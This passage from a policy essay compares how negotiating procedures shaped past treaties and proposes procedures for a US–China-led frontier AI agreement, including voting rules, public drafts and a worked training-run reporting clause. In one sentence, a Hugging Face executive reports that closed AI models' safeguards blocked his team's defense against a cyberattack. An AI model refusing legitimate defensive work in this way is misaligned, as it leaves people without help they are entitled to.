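The chemical and biological weapons talks used nearly the same method. Leonard notes that Tóth, who chaired the biological weapons talks, was following the example of the chairs of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks. Of the two, only the chemical weapons talks produced a treaty, so a chair's text is not enough to secure one.

The biological weapons talks also had an unusually broad mandate. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that it doomed them from the start, because states could agree on it in 1994 only by including everyone's aims:

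- Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance.
- Russia insisted on "definitions" and later proposed permitted quantities of dangerous germs, which Ward suspects would have sheltered an illegal programme.
- Developing countries insisted on a section about trade and scientific cooperation. Iran, India, Pakistan and China then proposed that a panel of experts could overrule a government's refusal to export equipment.

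Ward believes the talks would have failed even if the United States had not rejected the text. The article takes the Western side throughout, and the American rejection came too early for anyone to test Ward's claim.

The American position was less settled than it looked. Donald Mahley, the ambassador who announced the rejection, wrote in 2010 that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. Government agencies worked out what was wrong with other countries' proposals but did not develop alternatives. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, take this as evidence that Washington never seriously studied what might work. They supported the protocol at the time, but the admission they cite comes from Mahley, their opponent. For the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, the president himself had announced the push for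 a target date.

Comparing the two cybercrime treaties provides little evidence that openness strengthens safeguards, since the Budapest safeguards are slightly stronger in substance despite their lower total score. But the UN talks had a much wider membership, and the two texts are not independent, because the UN negotiators borrowed heavily from Budapest. The change within the Budapest talks is better evidence, because the safeguards clause gained 3 points after the committee began publishing drafts, while the participating governments stayed much the same. The approaching end date may also have contributed to that gain.

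The AI convention offers the weakest comparison, because the only text from the open stage is the preparatory committee's non-binding advice. The committee's recommendations on whistleblowers and human review did not become duties in the treaty, but governments may just have been more careful with a text that would bind them. The scores do not help much, because the strictest December 2023 option on companies (7 points) and the final clause (5 points) were both written when the group was already closed.

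### Closed drafting and people without a delegation

The Budapest Convention's precise police powers and the rules on challenge inspection both came out of private meetings, so closed drafting did not weaken every part of these treaties. The weak or weakened clauses mostly protect people who had no delegation. These people include crime suspects in the first public Budapest draft, people on whom security agencies hold data, whistleblowers in the AI convention, and civilians who might be near an autonomous weapon.

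Absence from the room only partly explains these losses. The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention protects personal data in detail despite its closed drafting, and the UN cybercrime treaty's list of crimes became shorter after campaigners had to leave the room. In both cases, governments in the room wanted the same result as those outside it. Closed drafting seems most dangerous to protections that no government in the room needs for its own purposes.

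Even then, closing the talks may remove only the last chance to object. Governments first accepted the security exception in the data protection convention in front of campaigners, and diplomats later extended it in private.

### Deadlines and chair's texts

Deadlines produce both agreement and vague wording, often in the same treaty. The three texts that met their first end date average 8 points and the five that missed it average 6.8, the opposite of what one would expect if time pressure generally weakened treaties. Eight texts are too few to prove much, though, and talks on difficult subjects are more likely to run late. All five late texts eventually became treaties, so missing a date often doesn't prevent agreement. Delegates know this, and in Cartagena few of them took the official Friday deadline seriously, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

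States that still disagree widely when time runs out often postpone the dispute. Falkner concludes that governments could agree on the biosafety protocol because they postponed decisions on the labelling of commodities, liability for damage and the details of aid. On liability, the protocol only requires the parties to start a process and try to finish it within four years. The Nagoya negotiators also postponed the question of resources that cross borders. In the AI convention, governments left a wide disagreement unresolved by using the words "other appropriate measures".

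When a chair drafts the complete text, the result can be precise or vague, depending on how much precision the states will accept. Von Wagner's text on chemical weapons set exact time limits for inspections, while Japan's compromise in Nagoya used vague wording on old disputes.

Timing affects whether a chair's text succeeds, but extra time helps mainly governments that are looking for a way to agree. Von Wagner presented his text about ten weeks before the Conference on Disarmament adopted the treaty, which gave governments a summer to study it. Koester's text appeared in Cartagena on the eve of the official deadline, and delegates later asked why he had not presented it sooner. Tóth issued his more than seven months before the target date, and it still failed.

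### What observers change

Access to the drafts seems to have mattered more than access to the negotiations. Critics of the Budapest Convention, who had no seat, got more of what they wanted than observers who could speak in formal sessions of the UN cybercrime talks. This is probably because most of the Budapest drafters came from states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so critics could accuse them of falling short of their own commitments.

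Information alone achieved little in the biological weapons talks, which failed despite a large supply of ideas. Between 1997 and 2001, a project at the University of Bradford produced more than 50 papers for the negotiators, including three versions of a complete protocol. Dando and Whitby, who took part in these efforts, describe contributions on nearly every disputed subject.

Orsini and Compagnon reach a similar conclusion about the biodiversity protocols. Conversations in corridors and at side events drew attention to particular points but had little effect on the final decisions. They argue that campaigners gained real access only when a government included them in its own delegation. Publicity may have had more effect. Chee, who campaigned for a strong biosafety protocol, believes the open procedure exposed the main exporting countries' trade interests and even isolated those countries.

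Vikberg found no clear difference between citizen groups and economic groups in their effect on how many policies an organization adopts, but the finding does not cover how strong those policies are. Judging by the treaties, observers of all kinds mainly supply information and publicity. They can change a clause if they see the draft in time and the change requires little of governments.

### The decision rule

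The decision rule matters more than secrecy, deadlines or observers when a negotiating state would rather have no treaty. The talks on biological weapons and on autonomous weapons both ran by consensus. The first ended without a text, and the second have not yet produced a treaty. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus and had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the vote did not make the treaty binding, because it can enter into force only after 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it.

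The decision rule matters much less when all the important states want an agreement. Consensus talks on chemical weapons, biosafety and genetic resources produced clauses that scored 7 or 8 points. In the UN cybercrime talks, only about twenty states voted against the safeguards, so even a simple majority rule would have kept them. The safeguards survived because states could call a vote, which showed how few opposed them.

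### The predictions from theory

Two of the seven predictions failed. States did not reliably settle bracketed text faster in private. The small groups in Cartagena failed, the closed AI drafting group was deadlocked in January 2024, and the UN cybercrime talks were deadlocked a month later despite a year of informal meetings. Observers also did not have the most influence when they could speak and propose wording. The Budapest critics achieved more from outside the talks.

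A third prediction is that holding talks in private strengthens duties that the most vocal observers oppose and weakens those they support. The autonomous weapons safeguards fit this prediction, but the list of crimes in the UN cybercrime talks does not, because it shrank as campaigners had wanted.

The other four predictions held up better, with exceptions. Changes made in private often hurt people who had no delegation, but not in the Second Protocol. Late clauses usually became vaguer where states disagreed strongly, although the UN cybercrime convention gained a fairly specific rights clause in its last months. One of the more speculative predictions was that, under consensus, late concessions would go to states that could do without a treaty. They tended to, but the grain exporters had to concede on scientific uncertainty. The prediction that clauses change after observers gain access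 holds for Budapest, but in the landmine talks governments seem to have admitted observers because they already agreed with them.

### How much power and interests explain

A sceptic can explain most of this without giving procedure any independent role. Powerful states know what they want from a treaty, choose the forum and rules most likely to deliver it, and stay out if the result disappoints them. Equal formal rights do not prevent this. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) examines consensus decisions in the world trade system and finds that, when states bargain on the basis of power, their outside resources invisibly weight the process. The outcome can be lopsided even though every state has agreed to it.

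The treaties provide plenty of support. The United States asked for closed drafting of the AI convention, and Russia wanted the autonomous weapons talks to stay in a forum where it had a veto. States bargain even over a mandate, and the one for the biological weapons talks already contained the disputes that Ward blames for their failure. Procedure never brought a major power into a treaty it did not want in any of these negotiations.

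But major powers did accept individual clauses they disliked. Russia and China let the Chemical Weapons Convention go forward despite objections to its costs and reach, because they preferred it to no convention. There is usually a range between the text a government wants and the worst text it would accept, and procedure helps determine where in that range the negotiators end up. Monheim makes a version of this argument about the climate talks.

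Interests are also less fixed than the sceptical case requires. According to Mahley, the United States never worked out what kind of biological weapons protocol it could support. A government that has not decided what it wants may be open to a good proposal, or it may reject everything, as the United States did in 2001.

Powerful states do not always control the procedure. Denmark presided over the Copenhagen conference only because it had exchanged its turn with Mexico, as Depledge recalls in Global Policy. Denmark proved the less successful host, but nobody chose it to make the talks fail. Russia started the UN cybercrime negotiations and got the chair it wanted, but it did not get the treaty it wanted. States often choose procedures years before they know which clauses those procedures will help.

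Power and interests therefore seem to decide whether there is a treaty, which major states join it and whether its largest exemption survives. Procedure has more influence on when the talks finish, how carefully governments write the secondary clauses and whether they find a compromise nobody had proposed at the start. The largest gains after a change of procedure were 3 points out of 12, for the Budapest safeguards and the biosafety rules on grain. Politics moved in the same direction in the biosafety talks, so procedure probably accounts for only part of that gain.

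Even this modest estimate may be too high for technology treaties in general. It comes only from negotiations that began, and governments seldom open talks on a subject where the most powerful states see nothing to gain.

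## Procedures for a binding agreement on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of late 2026, no treaty in force limits how companies or governments develop it. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems, have agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. But they have not opened treaty negotiations, so the procedure for such talks is undecided.

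### The American–Chinese dialogue

During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The United States kept its export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

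Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Each published its own wording, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026" and "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

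On November 10 Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

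Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

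It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month, and neither government appears to have published a result. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Other possible forums

The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, but the Assembly asked the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to negotiate, and excluded military AI. The Assembly also created a scientific panel to supply evidence.

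The Security Council took up AI on September 23, 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In July, China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

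Each of these forums lacks something a treaty would need. The bilateral dialogue includes only the two most important states. The UN dialogue includes everyone but has no mandate to negotiate, and the Chinese organization does not include the United States.

### Published proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most complete model texts. Its authors, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and their use. They would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement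 does not yet exist.

Other proposals are less detailed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an open letter, asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It did not specify a forum for the negotiations, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. The United States and China have in effect started with the last step, an alert system between the two countries. This is easier because a warning does not require either government to restrict its own companies. But as Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin, an alert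 system does nothing until something has gone wrong. He argues that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out a more concrete agenda. It proposes that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what follows if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told its writer that California could move first and build trust while the federal government moves slowly. California could pioneer a reporting system, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

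Some specialists think any bargaining is premature. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from government agencies meet often, without negotiating concessions. The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft, but the paper describes even this as too ambitious for the next phase. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a practical obstacle, which is that neither government yet has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy.

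These are good reasons to begin technical work before treaty talks, but weaker reasons to postpone planning the talks. Experts who have already agreed on how to measure a training run would save negotiators months. Most of the proposals also cover what states should agree on in much more detail than who should write the text.

### What differs from the earlier treaties

Most of the earlier negotiations had to cover activities in many countries. Only a few states and companies build frontier AI, so fewer governments need to change their conduct. But each of those governments can defeat the purpose of a treaty by staying out, whereas the landmine ban was useful even without the great powers.

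Companies also know more than governments about how their systems work. This was true of the chemical industry, but inspectors can sample a chemical plant's products. To check a claim about an AI system, they may need access to a data centre's records or to the model itself. A careless inspection could expose model weights, the numbers a competitor would need to copy the system. States may also want to keep some inspection methods secret, because a cheat who knows how inspectors find hidden chips can hide them better.

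Finally, the technology changes while diplomats negotiate. The eight completed texts in the comparison took between one and eight and a half years, with a median just under four. At the median pace, talks that opened in January 2027 would produce a text in late 2030. Ratification would then take more time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four further years to enter into force, and the biosafety protocol more than three.

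Forecasts of AI progress vary widely, but several leave less time than that. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. An ordinary treaty process has time to finish if Erdil is right, but even the single year that the landmine ban took may be too long if the AI Futures Project is right.

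States can shorten the second stage. International law allows them to apply a treaty provisionally from signature, before it enters into force, if they agree. They can also require only a small number of ratifications, as long as these include ratifications by the few indispensable states.

### Two states or many

Direct talks between the United States and China are the fastest route, because two governments can negotiate without rules of procedure, a voting rule or an elected chair, and these two already have a dialogue. After years of inconclusive talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the text of the 1963 nuclear test ban in Moscow in under two weeks, then opened it to all other countries. They were this fast partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades. An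 American–Chinese agreement could similarly leave out whatever is hardest to inspect.

Limits on computing power are easier to enforce with help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are essential to the production of advanced chips. Countries without leading companies fear that safety rules will keep them behind. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a criticism of American chip controls. Developing countries raised the same complaint about export controls on chemicals, and the 1992 deal included a response to it.

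The two leading states could draft the central duty and then bring in the others by a date announced in advance. The newcomers would need something real to negotiate, such as access to safe AI systems, technical aid and seats on the governing body. If they could only accept or refuse a finished text, they would likely raise the same objections that delegations raised to the chair's draft in Cartagena.

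### Consensus or a vote

Consensus protects the states whose participation matters most by letting them block decisions, but it gives the same power to every other state, including one that wants no treaty or has an unrelated dispute. In the talks on autonomous weapons, a disagreement over observers held up the agenda.

A two-thirds vote would stop a single state from blocking the text. But if the majority outvoted the United States or China, the treaty would be missing one of the two countries it is mainly meant to govern. A better rule for frontier AI might require the votes of two-thirds of the participants, including both the United States and China. This would give the two countries a veto they would have in practice anyway, while no other state could block the text alone.

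The rule would openly give some states more power than others. Most delegations rejected a 1984 American plan to give the superpowers permanent seats on a chemical weapons inspection panel, and India or the EU could object just as strongly to privileged votes. The rule would be more acceptable if it applied only to adoption of the final text. States could settle the agenda, the timetable and other procedural questions by simple majority.

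### Public drafts, private bargaining

Negotiators could publish each draft but bargain over it in closed sessions. Officials could then discuss their own laboratories' weaknesses frankly, and outsiders could still see which duties had changed. The Budapest talks on cybercrime suggest that access to drafts can matter more than attending the negotiations.

Security officials may object that publishing even a draft tells rivals too much. This is reasonable for some technical methods but not for the duties themselves. States could publish what inspectors may examine, how soon they must arrive and when a government may refuse them. They could put the details of how inspectors detect tampering in a confidential protocol, provided that it cannot narrow the published duties. A governing body whose members have security clearance could check that the protocol meets this condition.

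Publishing drafts may also lead a government to disown a possible concession once its domestic opponents can read it, and confidentiality rules cannot remove this risk. The secretariat could reduce it by publishing drafts without naming the states behind each option. This would make it harder for researchers to tell which state weakened a clause, but negotiators would have one less reason to posture.

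### Who should sit in the technical group

A technical group should include company engineers and the government specialists who test AI models, because neither ministries nor companies can write workable definitions alone. The group could also try out its rules, as chemical companies did through trial inspections. Given Asia Society's account of divided responsibilities, each government's team should include someone who can speak for its security agencies. Otherwise the experts may agree on a test that their own government later forbids.

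Companies might write rules that suit themselves. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Companies also disagree with one another. Clement Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against a cyberattack, the models' safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A group of only Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese equivalents would probably have overlooked this problem.

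The group should therefore include independent evaluators and developers of open models, and companies should advise but not vote. Publishing the group's reasons for each definition would let outside engineers look for loopholes.

States should settle observer rights for campaign groups before the talks start. The UN cybercrime treaty shows the danger of waiting, since its future parties are still arguing over who may attend their meetings. But a hostile government can use a dispute over observers to delay the opening session, so a default rule would help. If states have not agreed on their own rule within a month, observers could attend unless a third of the participants object, as in many environmental talks. Observers' rights to receive every draft and to comment before a decision matter more than the number of seats they get.

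### Deadlines, packages and annexes

A deadline and a complete text work better together, because negotiators with only a deadline tend to agree on vague wording, and those with only a text can leave it unsettled for years. The chair should come from a country that both leading states trust and that does not build leading systems. Negotiators also need to narrow their disputes before the last month, since a chair cannot invent a definition of a training run that late.

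The chair also needs concessions to trade. Loosening American chip controls was one of Xi's main aims in September, but the United States kept them out of its alert proposal and, according to AsiaOne, tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the main unresolved disputes. Keeping chips out makes an alert system easier to agree on, but it removes the most obvious concession the United States could offer in return for inspections in China. A chair could propose a limited exchange, such as licences for chips in data centres that accept inspection. American officials would reply that such chips still strengthen a military rival, and procedure could not settle that disagreement.

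Technical annexes are the best place for numbers that will soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's quick procedure for changes is too slow for AI, because even an uncontested change can take 330 days or more. An AI annex could allow two weeks for evaluation, 30 days for objections and 30 days before a change takes effect, for a total of 74 days.

Parliaments may resist a body that can change their companies' duties in ten weeks. A majority could also use the quick procedure to relax a threshold. States could therefore use the quick procedure only to tighten a threshold within a range fixed by the treaty, and require a slower procedure to relax it or set it outside that range.

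### A reporting clause over twelve months

Suppose that states want to know about large training runs before they happen. An early public draft includes this article:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers on its territory notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before starting a training run above the threshold in Annex A. Inspectors may visit the data centre to check the notice. The Conference of the Parties may change the threshold by a two-thirds vote.

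Some states would prefer a cap that bans training runs above a certain size. A reporting duty is easier to accept, and because a cap would need the same definitions and inspections, negotiators could add one later.

Annex A sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. The time this takes depends on the hardware:

*time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use)*

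On 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and used at 40% of capacity, the run takes about 29 days. On 100,000 chips it takes less than three. A government can delay a chemical weapons inspection for up to five days, so inspectors on that timetable could arrive after the larger data centre had finished. The clause therefore requires advance notice, and the treaty would also need to protect the data centre's records from deletion.

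| Month | Step | How the clause could weaken | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States adopt the mandate | It calls for an "instrument" without saying whether it will bind | Name a binding agreement, and fix the end date, voting rule and observer rights |
| 2–3 | The technical group defines a training run | Companies choose a definition they can avoid | Independent evaluators try to evade it, using records of past runs |
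| 4–5 | The secretariat publishes the draft and takes comments for six weeks | Outsiders see the text only after states have settled it | Publish before the bargaining starts |
| 6–8 | Delegations bargain in private | A broad security exception appears and inspections disappear | Publish a new draft after each session, with reasons for every new exception |
| 9 | The chair presents a complete text | The chair trades away part of the clause for something unrelated | Explain each compromise in a public note |
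| 10–11 | Governments and observers study the text, and inspectors rehearse at one American and one Chinese data centre | A capital rejects what its delegates accepted | Have security and industry ministries comment by the end of month 10 |
| 12 | States adopt the text | They postpone the threshold in order to finish | Keep 10²⁵ as the default unless they agree on another number |

The early draft scores 11 out of 12 on the sheet for textual strength. It loses a point only because it does not limit reservations or withdrawal. Without the safeguards, it could end up like this:

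> Each Party shall, as appropriate, ensure that developers on its territory notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before starting a continuous training run above a threshold that the Conference of the Parties will recommend at its first meeting. This Article does not apply to activities that protect national security.

This version scores 4. Private bargaining in months 6 to 8 lowered its score by three points, because the security exception excluded a large field from the agreement and the negotiators dropped the inspectors. Security agencies and companies could both have wanted these changes, and nobody in the room had a reason to object. If the secretariat had published the exception in month 7, other governments and observers could have proposed a narrower one. For example, a military developer could keep its model's purpose and design secret but still let inspectors confirm how much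 computing power it used. That would restore at least one point for scope and another for monitoring.

The text lost four points in the last session. Delegates could not agree on a threshold, so they left it to a later meeting, which could only recommend one. Someone also added the qualifier "as appropriate". If the default threshold had been 10²⁵, a state that wanted a higher one would have had to win support for it, and the default would have stood if time ran out. A rule against new wording in the last three days might also have kept out "as appropriate", though delegates can waive such a rule if they all want to finish.

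The word "continuous" counted for nothing on the sheet but could do the most damage. A developer could pause a 29-day run twice and describe it as three shorter runs, each below the threshold. An outside evaluator would probably notice this problem in an afternoon, but diplomats might think the word harmless, which is the strongest practical reason to give technical observers the text early.

A twelve-month calendar is ambitious because it depends on technical work that governments have hardly begun. Only the landmine ban went from invitation to agreed text that quickly, and the states negotiating it already wanted a ban. If the technical group could not agree on a definition by month 3, it would be better to delay the whole calendar by two months than to keep the final date and cut the time for comments.

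### Political will and urgency

Sceptics can object that these procedures do not matter while the leading governments do not want limits. On September 24 Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The earlier treaties support this objection, since no procedure brought a major power into a treaty it did not want.

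Political will can appear quickly, and it may not last. The chemical weapons negotiators could act quickly when politics changed because they already had a long draft and years of technical work. If they had started without these, they might have missed the opportunity. Governments can prepare definitions, trial inspections and a draft on AI at little expense, without first promising to sign anything. The American position has already moved slightly. The administration that rejected guardrails in September announced a principle of human control over major military action in November, although that pledge restricts it much less than a limit on training would.

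The objection that openness would slow an urgent deal is stronger. Outsiders can delay talks, and governments might have only weeks to respond after a serious accident. In the calendar above, however, the only step reserved for outside comment takes six weeks, a small part of a year. Observers read the chair's text while governments do, so that stage adds no time. The comment period could save more time than it takes if commenters find a loophole that would otherwise force states to reopen the treaty.

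In an emergency, the United States and China could agree privately on a temporary measure, such as immediate notice of very large runs, that expires after twelve months. The expiry date would give both governments a reason to negotiate a permanent text in the open. They might renew the temporary measure instead, so it should allow only one extension. An incident hotline needs even less scrutiny, because it mainly affects the two governments that use it. Rules that let inspectors or police examine private data affect people who have no delegation at the talks, so governments should not adopt them permanently without giving those people time to read the draft.
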